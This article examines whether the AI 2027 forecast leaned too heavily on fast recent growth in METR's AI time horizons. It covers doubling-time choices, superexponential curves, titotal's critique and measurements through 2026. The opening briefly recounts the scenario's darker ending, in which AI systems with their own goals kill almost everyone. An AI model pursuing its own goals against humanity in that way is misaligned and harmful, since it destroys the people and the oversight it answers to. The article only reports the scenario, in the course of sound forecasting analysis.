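# The objection that AI 2027 relied on the fast recent growth in AI task length

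## How AI 2027 turned task lengths into a forecast

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, is a detailed scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop over the rest of the decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. In the story, AI systems take over the programming work at the leading American AI company in early 2027. This speeds up research so much that about a year later the company has AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In the darker one, the company keeps racing to develop AI, and AI systems with their own goals kill almost everyone in 2030.

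Much of the criticism of AI 2027 concerns its date. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) make the numerical case for that date in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, and Nikola Jurkovic was then a part-time intern at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch also contributed estimates. The supplement extends a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Critics object that it relies on the fast growth of 2024 and early 2025, even though the trend since 2019 was slower, and that it then allows growth to become even faster.

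Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. To meet their full definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers writing and running experiments, but not deciding which ones are worth doing. All the dramatic events in the scenario follow from this milestone, because AI research depends on code.

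The "2027" in the title was the mode of the team's forecast, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates with half the probability on either side, were later because the forecast had a long tail of late dates. At launch, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it readable, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo's median for the explosive phase had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and that other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He added that readers might think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Many people missed this, and in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team complained that newspapers had compared its old mode with its newer medians. It also conceded that it had not reported the old medians very prominently.

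The choice of 2027 predated the timelines supplement, so the year did not come from the model. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland recalled that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and that the supplement came late, when moving the story by a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting. The supplement served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. A flaw in it therefore doesn't automatically invalidate the scenario, but the supplement is the part of the argument that outsiders can check.

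### How METR measures a time horizon

The data on task lengths come from METR. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or two, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. One task that takes about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data files from one format to another, then write a script that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a financial backtesting program run about 30 times faster.

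METR measured how long tasks take by paying skilled professionals to do most of them and timing the attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose lengths METR's researchers estimated. METR then ran each of 13 AI models, released between 2019 and 2025, about eight times on each task and recorded how often it succeeded.

Success falls as tasks get longer. According to METR's plain-language summary of the paper (2025), the best models of early 2025 succeeded almost always on tasks that take people under 4 minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks of more than about 4 hours. For each model Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve through these results, which one can write as

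p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task for a human, and β sets how steeply success drops off. When t equals h, p is exactly one half. So h is the model's 50% time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. (These figures imply a β of about 1, so the odds of success are roughly h divided by t. For a 15-minute task, that is 59 to 15, or nearly 4 to 1.) METR's headline figures use the 50% horizon, but AI 2027's forecast uses 80%, on the view that an AI replacing programmers has to be fairly reliable. The choice changes the length of the horizon but barely affects its growth rate, since Kwa and colleagues found almost the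 same trend for both. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that AI reaches an 80% success rate on tasks of a given length about 14 months after it reaches 50%.

The 50% horizons from 2019 to early 2025 lie close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release dates. This means that the horizon grew roughly exponentially, with a constant doubling time (the time it takes to double) of 212 days, or about seven months (95% interval: 171 to 249 days).

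But the newest models were above the trend line. Fitting only the 2024 models gave a doubling time of 104 days, about three and a half months. Kwa and colleagues had much less confidence in this recent trend, because only six models fell in 2024 and early 2025, and they wrote that the gap was hard to tell from noise. They estimated that AI would reach a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031 on the long-run trend. On the recent trend, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028.

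An AI with a time horizon of an hour cannot necessarily do any given hour of a programmer's work. Computers score all of METR's tasks, and the people who set the times were new to each task. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. Real projects are also messier than the tasks, with vague goals and no ready-made test of whether the work is done. METR has since enlarged the suite, to 228 tasks according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), but a horizon still depends on the particular tasks and the people who timed them.

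### Extending the trend

Lifland and Jurkovic called their simpler method "time-horizon extension". It estimates how many doublings in task length separate the AI of March 2025 from a superhuman coder, and how long those doublings will take.

The forecast starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The two forecasters chose very different end points. Jurkovic put the required horizon at 1.5 working months, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to two working years. One of his reasons was that METR's own human testers, scored the way the AIs are, have a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might beat people at a lot of coding well before its horizon reaches years. Lifland put it at 10 working years, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years. He thought a horizon of about six months would be enough if it were measured on real work and timed against the best engineers, but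 he raised the figure steeply because METR's tasks are cleaner than real work and its human times are slow. His interval is so wide because he was unsure how METR's task times convert to time on real work.

The disagreement looks smaller when measured in doublings. If a working year is 2,000 hours, Jurkovic's requirement is about 10 doublings above 15 minutes, and Lifland's is about 16.

Both forecasters estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an interval from 2.5 to 9 months. The estimate falls between METR's long-run and recent trends. They also allowed for the pace to change. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to subexponential growth, in which doublings take longer and longer. Jurkovic gave the same three cases 50%, 40% and 10%. These weights are opinion. Lifland told AXRP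 that superexponential growth seemed right to him, but that he knew of little empirical support for it and many others disagreed, so he gave the two main cases similar weight.

A superhuman coder must be fast and cheap as well as reach the required horizon, so AI 2027 added 4 months, with an interval of half a month to 30 months. It also subtracted about 1.2 months because companies have better models in-house than those they release.

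Finally, as AI gets better at coding, it should help its developers improve the next AI, so the remaining doublings should take less time. Lifland's middle estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress (finding better methods rather than buying more chips) 8.5 times as fast, while Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. The simulation gradually raises the pace to the estimated speed as AI approaches the superhuman coder milestone, though an error in the code overstated the speedup before that point. They attributed only half of AI progress in 2024 to better algorithms and the rest to computing power, so overall progress speeds up by less than those multiples.

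The April 2025 simulation held a few of these inputs fixed, including the 15 minutes, the 10% change per doubling and the one-half share of algorithmic progress. Most of the others are lognormal distributions, which treat an estimate as equally likely to be too low or too high by a factor of two. The simulation draws one value from each distribution, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. One run might draw a 3-month doubling time, a required horizon of two working months and superexponential growth; its last doubling ends in late 2026, before counting any help from AI research. Another might draw 8 months, 100 working years and exponential growth, and end in 2038. The forecast is the share of runs that end in each year. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the physicist who writes as titotal put the program at about 300 lines of code and added that its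 short length is not necessarily a bad thing.

### The second method and the April 2025 results

Lifland put more weight on the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which the forecasters expected AI to roughly match the best humans in 2026 if past scores followed an S-curve. It then lists what such an AI would still lack and estimates how many months closing each gap would take at the 2024 rate of progress. Lifland's middle estimates included 18 months for handling month-long tasks, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, 3 for coping with large codebases and 5.5 for unforeseen gaps. Like the first method, this one then shortens the total to account for AI's help with research. The two methods are not fully independent, because the largest of these gaps is itself estimated by a time-horizon projection, with the same weights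 on exponential and superexponential growth. That projection covers far fewer doublings than the one in the first method, so the shape of the curve affects the forecast less.

The table gives the results of April 2025. Each cell has the median year for a superhuman coder, with the 80% interval in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch (three forecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | no forecast |
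| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The last row gives the forecasters' actual views, which allow for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. Lifland's view was three years later than the year in the scenario's title, and FutureSearch's was six years later. All of the forecasts assume that no catastrophe or deliberate slowdown interferes. The objection about fast recent growth applies most strongly to the top row, where Lifland's median was August 2027 and the most likely year was 2026.

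### Where the speed comes from

Lifland's top-row figure is August 2027, despite the high requirement, partly because the doublings start out short and can get shorter. Sixteen doublings at METR's long-run rate of seven months each would last until about late 2034. At 4.5 months each, they would end in spring 2031, and if each doubling also took 10% less time than the last, they would end in spring 2028. This arithmetic uses middle values and is no substitute for the simulation, but it shows that a short starting doubling time and shrinking doublings each take about three years off the forecast. Even together, they give a date slightly later than August 2027, and fewer than half of Lifland's runs had shrinking doublings, so AI speeding up research has to account for much of the remaining difference.

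*Beyond The Last Horizon*, an AI Futures Project blog post explaining the method, acknowledges it was "kind of a coincidence" that two projections both gave 2027. METR's recent trend, extended in a straight line, reached a one-month horizon that year. The AI 2027 simulation reached a more advanced milestone just as soon because it gave more weight to superexponential growth.

METR's measurements are direct evidence about the starting doubling time, and they are also relevant to whether each doubling takes less time than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic cited the acceleration of 2024 in support of both, so they used results from the same few models twice to move the forecast earlier. The third source of speed, faster research, lay almost entirely in the future. Jurkovic guessed that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster than without them.

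## Whether to project the recent or the long-run doubling time

The starting doubling time had more data behind it than any other input that makes the forecast early. Lifland and Jurkovic used three figures: METR's long-run doubling time of 7 months, its recent one of 3.5 months, and one of 2.5 months since late 2023 on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real problems from open-source software projects. They thought the longer trends were more robust but noted that the latest ones were faster, and they weighed these considerations to reach a median of about 4.5 months.

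Each run of AI 2027's simulation drew its own doubling time, so the common summary that it projected a 4-month doubling time is inexact. Under the forecasters' interval of 2.5 to 9 months, about 22% of the draws are 7 months or slower and about 27% are 3.5 months or faster. The forecast therefore allowed for a return to the long-run trend as one of the slower possibilities. A better complaint is that the 3.5-month and 2.5-month figures cover nearly the same period, so two of the three numbers came from the fast growth of 2024.

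The table shows how long it would take to get from 15 minutes to each forecaster's required horizon if growth were exponential. It leaves out the AI research speedup and the adjustment for cost and speed.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | At 3.5 months each | At 4.5 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic: 1.5 working months (240 hours) | 9.9 | 35 months | 45 months | 69 months |
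| Lifland: 10 working years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 57 months | 73 months | 114 months |

Lengthening the doubling time from 4.5 months to 7 adds two years to Jurkovic's path and nearly three and a half to Lifland's, which requires more doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, the two forecasters' disagreement about the required horizon accounts for a 28-month difference between their paths, so the doubling time matters about as much as what a superhuman coder has to be able to do. The differences are smaller in the full simulation because the AI research speedup shortens the later doublings.

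### A burst or the new normal

titotal's objection is that a projection over many doublings needs the long-run rate. Moore's law, the decades-old tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, has had many stretches of faster or slower growth, and anyone who extended one of the fast stretches would have gone wrong. The growth of 2024 might be a stretch like that, or just noise.

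METR suggested that growth may have sped up because AI companies had recently begun training models to act as agents, which work through many steps with tools instead of answering in one go. But METR warned that this could be a "one-time boost from picking low-hanging fruit", after which growth would slow again.

titotal also argued that release dates can make growth look faster than it is. Lifland and Jurkovic had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training them: by rumour, GPT-4 came out 7 months after its initial training finished, while Grok 3 took about a month. They counted this in favour of accelerating growth, but it points the other way. Suppose two models come out 12 months apart, and the older one waited 7 months for release while the newer one waited a single month. The company really trained them 18 months apart, so the progress between them took half as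 long again as the release dates suggest. titotal offered this only as a toy calculation, since GPT-4 probably improved while it waited, and the authors agreed to drop their argument. Still, a delay of one month has almost no room to shrink, so this effect can't explain fast growth after early 2025.

titotal called the choice of doubling time a "small-ish problem" and aimed the heavier criticism at the shape of the curve. Believing that the fast growth was the new normal would have been fine, in titotal's view, as long as the authors said so. Instead they had estimated the doubling time "as of Mar 2025", as if the current rate were obviously the one to extend.

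The long-run rate is not necessarily the safer choice, though. A forecast for the next five years needs the rate that will hold in those years, and if agent training changed how models improve, data from before the change are a poor guide. The long-run trend also has weaknesses. The later *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes it as a single, noisily measured trend that stitches together three benchmarks with differing properties.

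In December 2025 they also edited the label of the 4.5-month estimate to add that they had "extended" it "as a long-term trend". titotal had asked for this openness, but it came eight months late. Kokotajlo has said that the team's views on timelines predate METR's graph, but whether the supplement supports the scenario's date still depends on whether 4.5 months was a sensible estimate.

Lifland also pointed out that he gave more weight to the "benchmarks and gaps" method. titotal answered that the horizon projection inside this method starts from an even faster doubling time of about 3 months, the forecasters' guess for when AI masters RE-Bench. They chose 3 months partly because growth might have sped up by then, yet they applied it even to runs that were supposed to have exponential growth. On titotal's reading of the median values, the projection runs from about 2.5 hours to about 100.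 That is a little over five doublings, which take 16 months at 3 months each and 37 months at 7, so the second method still depends on the choice of doubling time, though less than the first.

### What later models showed

The first new evidence was ambiguous. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year so far, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, perhaps an 8-hour horizon by that summer, but METR measured OpenAI's new GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt's doubling time for 2024 is also much longer than the 104 days that Kwa and colleagues had found for the 2024 models, which suggests that estimates over such short periods are unstable.

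The AI 2027 team ran into the same instability when it calculated a doubling time from GPT-5's result and got either 7 or 4 months, depending on the start date. By METR's 50% horizons at the time, each doubling took about 4 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (56 minutes) to GPT-5 in August (138 minutes), but nearly 7 months if the start is OpenAI's o3 in April (94 minutes). In late 2025 the team slowed its estimate to between 5.5 and 6 months, which was in substance a concession to the critics, whatever its reasons.

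The estimated growth then sped up again, at first without any new models. In January, METR (2026) released a revised measurement, Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and dropped or repaired faulty ones. The new tasks changed the trend as follows.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
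| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row is hardly a test, because METR kept its old estimates for the models from before 2023. In the other rows, growth became faster because the new tasks lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it called the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition". It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The two figures for the period since 2023 are 5.4 and 4.3 months, so AI 2027's figure of 4.5 months lies between them.

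New models soon pushed the trend further, as Cotra (2026) described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she had added a few in case growth had become faster. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about 5 hours. Cotra now considered her forecast much too conservative.

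A simple test is to project forward at each rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025. The figures below are 50% horizons in hours, which grow about as fast as the 80% horizons in AI 2027's forecast.

| Model | Projected at 7 months | Projected at 4.5 months | Projected at 3.5 months | METR's estimate (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 (2.0 to 8.0) |
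| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 5.3 (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 9.6 | 12 (5.3 to 66) |

The long-run projection falls below METR's interval every time, but this depends on the starting point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes, and even a 7-month doubling time would just about fit if the projection started from the top of that range. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally either, because the test had too few long tasks left that could distinguish strong models. But the estimates kept coming in high, and in early 2026 the authors returned to a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, close to their original figure.

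By May 2026 METR was warning on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A one-hour horizon in February 2025 would have grown to about 8 hours by November 2026 at the long-run rate, or to 25 hours at 4.5 months per doubling. The match between the projected 25 hours and the measured 27 is partly luck, since the tasks had changed, but the 3.6-month estimate is also almost exactly the recent trend that METR had been so unsure about in spring 2025.

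### How far to trust the measurements

The errors in the human times that have been tested affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long tasks take. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, which makes sense, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that would change it, which is that METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks. If it did, its times for the long tasks are too short, and growth was even faster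 than METR estimated.

The scale itself is a bigger worry. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models were in this easy range in 2024. METR estimated 9 minutes for GPT-4o, released that May, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later. Part of the fast growth that Lifland and Jurkovic saw may therefore have come from the scale. Growth since then has been above that range, where task length tracks difficulty more closely, so it is better evidence of a real acceleration than the 2024 data.

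METR's later figures also include the help AI was already giving to AI research, which AI 2027's 4.5 months left out because the simulation added that speedup separately. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from a METR assessment of Anthropic that AI was making progress there about 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Removing a speedup of that size from a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 6 months, but this overcorrects, because the speedup was smaller earlier in the year. With the factor of 1.2 that they used for May, the result is 4.3 months. The doubling time without AI's help may therefore have been close to AI 2027's estimate or somewhat longer, so it is hard to argue from the November figure that 4.5 months was too cautious.

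Growth on METR's tasks may not match growth in useful work, either. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability. But those measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can easily train models by trial and error. Epoch cautioned that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much. Kinniment and colleagues did see improvement on tasks that are hard to score, though the 27 hours applies to tasks with checkable answers.

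The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. The extrapolated 80% horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam put this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This seriously challenges the forecast, which depends on AI doing real engineering, but a few months is a short period for measuring a growth rate. Also, if a fifth of even the short tasks in real work fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as being impossible as stated, the 80% horizon will stay tiny however good the AI becomes at long tasks.

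Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, is a different measure of real work, and it has grown quickly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that it rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months in surveys of Anthropic's staff. After a correction for an unusually strong recent model, the gain from AI (uplift minus one) was doubling about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo estimated 5 months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower. The staff probably overestimate their uplift, but this would distort the growth rate only if the bias were changing. Self-reports are weak evidence, but they don't depend on METR's choice of tasks.

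### Whether growth will slow down

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives a more precise version of the low-hanging fruit argument. It attributes the fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. While reinforcement learning took up a small share of a company's computing budget, the company could multiply that share many times without spending much more in total. Once the share is large, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The post therefore predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

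No slowdown was visible by November 2026. The post put the fast rate at tenfold a year, which equals a doubling every 3.6 months, the figure METR reported later that year. A trend line that spans many months would be slow to show a recent change, and growing help from AI could hide a slowdown in other sources of progress. The prediction also runs to the end of 2027, so it has not failed yet. But the fast growth has already lasted much longer than a forecaster who dismissed it as noise in April 2025 would have expected.

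### What the evidence of April 2025 supported

Fast growth lasted, but that does not show that Lifland and Jurkovic had good grounds for projecting it. They had six recent models, an explanation (agent training) that fit either a lasting change or a one-time gain, and a warning from METR that the acceleration might be noise. A forecaster who gave a narrow interval around a doubling time of either 3.5 or 7 months would have been overconfident, even though 3.5 months now looks good.

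By that standard, AI 2027's estimate holds up fairly well. The data could not settle which trend to project, so it was reasonable to choose a median between the two and an interval that covered both. This was still a judgement call, and AI 2027 should have said more plainly that its estimate depended on part of the acceleration lasting. It also fixed the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes, although METR's estimate for that model was uncertain and the model sat above the long-run trend line. If luck had doubled the model's measured horizon, the forecast was one doubling, or about four and a half months, too far ahead.

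Cotra's experience suggests that waiting for more data would not have made the choice easy. She had nine more months of measurements when she made her prediction in January 2026, and she still stayed close to the long-run trend. But a 4.5-month doubling time does not by itself imply a superhuman coder in 2027, since at that rate AI would not reach Lifland's required horizon until 2031.

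## Whether each doubling should come faster than the last

In 40 to 45% of the simulation's runs, each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the one before, so AI reached the target much sooner. This was the assumption titotal criticized most. Lifland and Jurkovic had described it in a sentence without giving an equation, so titotal worked one out.

Call the first doubling time T0 and the fraction by which each doubling shrinks a. The doublings then take T0, T0(1 − a), T0(1 − a)² and so on, and the first n of them together take

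t = T0 × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

Solving for n gives the number of doublings completed by time t, and the horizon is the starting horizon, H0, doubled that many times:

n = ln(1 − at/T0) / ln(1 − a)

H(t) = H0 × 2^n

As t approaches T0/a, the number of doublings n and the horizon both grow without limit. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time because their lengths shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1. With AI 2027's middle values of 4.5 months for T0 and 10% for a, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. The formula has no meaning after that, and titotal got a complex number when using it to calculate the horizon in 2030.

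The table shows when AI would reach various horizons from a start of 15 minutes, again leaving out any speedup from AI research.

| Required 80% horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 working years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 working years (top of Lifland's interval) | 104 months | 41 months |
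| Infinite | never | 45 months |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, the length of the horizon a superhuman coder needs matters much less. The gap between Lifland's path and Jurkovic's is 28 months under exponential growth, but 8 months with shrinking doublings. The date then depends mostly on how much each doubling shrinks. If each took 5% less time than the last, AI would reach a horizon of 10 working years after 51 months, and at 15% it would take 28 months. Yet Lifland told AXRP that the reasoning behind the fixed 10% had been roughly "We'll just set it to 0.9, seems roughly reasonable", where 0.9 is the length of each doubling relative to the last.

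### Why the starting horizon drops out

titotal noticed that the starting horizon does not appear in T0/a, so the date of infinity is the same whatever AI can do today. A Reddit user tested this by changing the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. In the superexponential case with middle values, the change delays Lifland's threshold by only about 8 months.

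*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the starting horizon shouldn't be lowered without changing anything else, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. If doublings get shorter as horizons grow, an AI with a much shorter horizon must be at an earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer. By this rule, the doubling time at a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would be about 16 years, and an infinite horizon would be more than 160 years away. A realistic error has a much smaller effect. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was half the measured one, the whole curve moves later by one doubling, or 5 months.

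This answers the nanosecond example well, though that case never arose in the forecast. But it assumes that the nature of the tasks makes a long horizon easier to double than a short one, and that assumption needs support.

### What past growth can show

The original supplement gave the 2024 speedup in growth as one reason to expect each doubling to come faster than the last. titotal objected that a one-time shift to a faster but constant growth rate, caused for example by the start of agent training, would explain the speedup equally well. The authors now agree that the recent speedup is weak evidence, and say they rely more on conceptual arguments.

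titotal also showed how little the data constrain the shape of the curve, by fitting two curves to METR's measurements. Each has three adjustable numbers. One is AI 2027's superexponential curve, for which the best fit was a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a doubling time of 4.6 months and a shrink of 8.4% per doubling. The other is a curve that titotal called "quadexp", in which the growth rate rises steadily but the horizon never becomes infinite. The two are almost indistinguishable over the past data, and titotal thought both fitted it better than the curves that AI 2027 actually used. By 2030, the superexponential curve has reached infinity, while quadexp has reached a few months.

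To make the same point more broadly, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, and endorsed none of them.

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with AI research speedups and Jurkovic's middle values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
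| The fast rate of 2024 and 2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | never | never |

The two fastest curves have already proved wrong. Jurkovic's threshold is a task length of 240 hours at 80% success, and in November 2026 the best public models had reached about 27 hours at 50% success. The second curve's failure matters more because that curve came from AI 2027's own middle values, though it also included the overstated speedup from AI research.

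The AI 2027 team liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit on their own blog, but they didn't accept that it left the choice between curves open. Lifland found quadexp less plausible than a curve that reaches infinity, for reasons mostly unrelated to how well either one fits. METR's researchers were more cautious given the same lack of data. One of them said they had left superexponential forecasts out of their paper as too speculative, because they couldn't tell whether doublings should speed up by 10% or 20%.

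### The argument from infinite horizons

AI 2027's main argument for faster doublings concerns an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), another version of METR's paper, makes essentially the same argument. Suppose an AI can do every task that human experts can do, with a success rate of at least 80%. Its 80% horizon is then infinite, because its success rate doesn't fall below 80% at any length. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if anyone ever builds such an AI, growth must at some point be faster than exponential.

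titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable, since taken literally it seems to involve tasks that a person could finish only in infinite time. Some of this disagreement comes from two different meanings of task length. On the human-relative meaning, which METR and the authors use, a task's length is the time that people who succeed take to do it. On the intrinsic meaning, length stands for difficulty itself, such as the number of steps or subtasks. However clever an AI is, some tasks will have too many steps for it, so an infinite intrinsic horizon makes little sense. An infinite human-relative horizon only requires the AI to manage whatever people can manage.

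One commenter on METR's results compared time horizons to measuring chess programs by how long a grandmaster must think about each move to beat them. That figure would rise steadily for years, then shoot up to infinity once the programs overtook the best humans, even though the programs had improved at an ordinary pace. Time horizons might behave the same way, in which case an infinite horizon would be less dramatic than it sounds.

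AI 2027 also adds conditions that METR does not set. To count as successful, the AI must finish as fast as a typical programmer who does that kind of work at an AI company, using no more than a programmer's share of the computing power. The AI therefore gets more time for longer tasks, just as people do. Lifland imagined human programmers sped up a hundredfold. If they could make 100 independent attempts at a task and recognise a success, they would need only a 1.6% chance on each attempt to succeed 80% of the time. Lifland took this as evidence that an AI far better than people would have an infinite horizon, though real attempts would hardly be independent, since someone who misunderstands a problem may well do so every time.

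METR computes task lengths only from people who succeeded. The mathematician Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, after many skilled people had failed. Under METR's method this would count as a seven-year task, though hardly anyone could do it in seven years. On many of the longer tasks in METR's own suite, fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. An AI could therefore beat every human at long tasks and still fail more than 20% of them, so its 80% horizon would be finite. Lifland prefers a definition in which the person always finishes eventually, but nobody has measured horizons that way.

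Timing is the bigger problem for the forecast, because even if horizons must become infinite one day, they could grow exponentially until shortly before then. Lifland's threshold is 10 working years, so the forecast needs doublings to shorten well before horizons reach that length. The forecasters concede that growth could stay close to exponential until near the end, though their best guess is that the change would be gradual and show up earlier. But the infinite-horizon argument gives no reason to expect it as early as a 15-minute horizon, where the simulation's superexponential runs began.

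### The argument from planning skills

The authors' other argument does bear on timing. They argue that long tasks depend heavily on skills they call long-horizon agency: making and revising plans, breaking a problem into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. A long project involves repeatedly attempting one part, checking it, and then moving on or rethinking the plan, so an improvement in these skills helps at every step of almost any long project. Short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, and a fact learned for one task may not help with the next. Doubling task length from 1,000 to 2,000 years should therefore take less progress than doubling it from one minute to two.

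Kokotajlo had made a similar case when METR first published its results. He argued that an AI that can do tasks of one length but not longer ones must lack some skill that only the longer ones require. People have a limited number of such skills, and 10 days of work requires few that one day of work doesn't. If AI acquires skills at a steady pace, each doubling should take less time than the last.

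titotal was sceptical that long tasks work this way, even for people. An amateur can often get through a week-long programming job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long project takes someone with years of experience. For AI the problem could be worse, because it learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones. The argument also treats skills as things an AI either has or lacks. If planning is something that AI can always do a little better, there may be no point at which it runs out of skills to learn.

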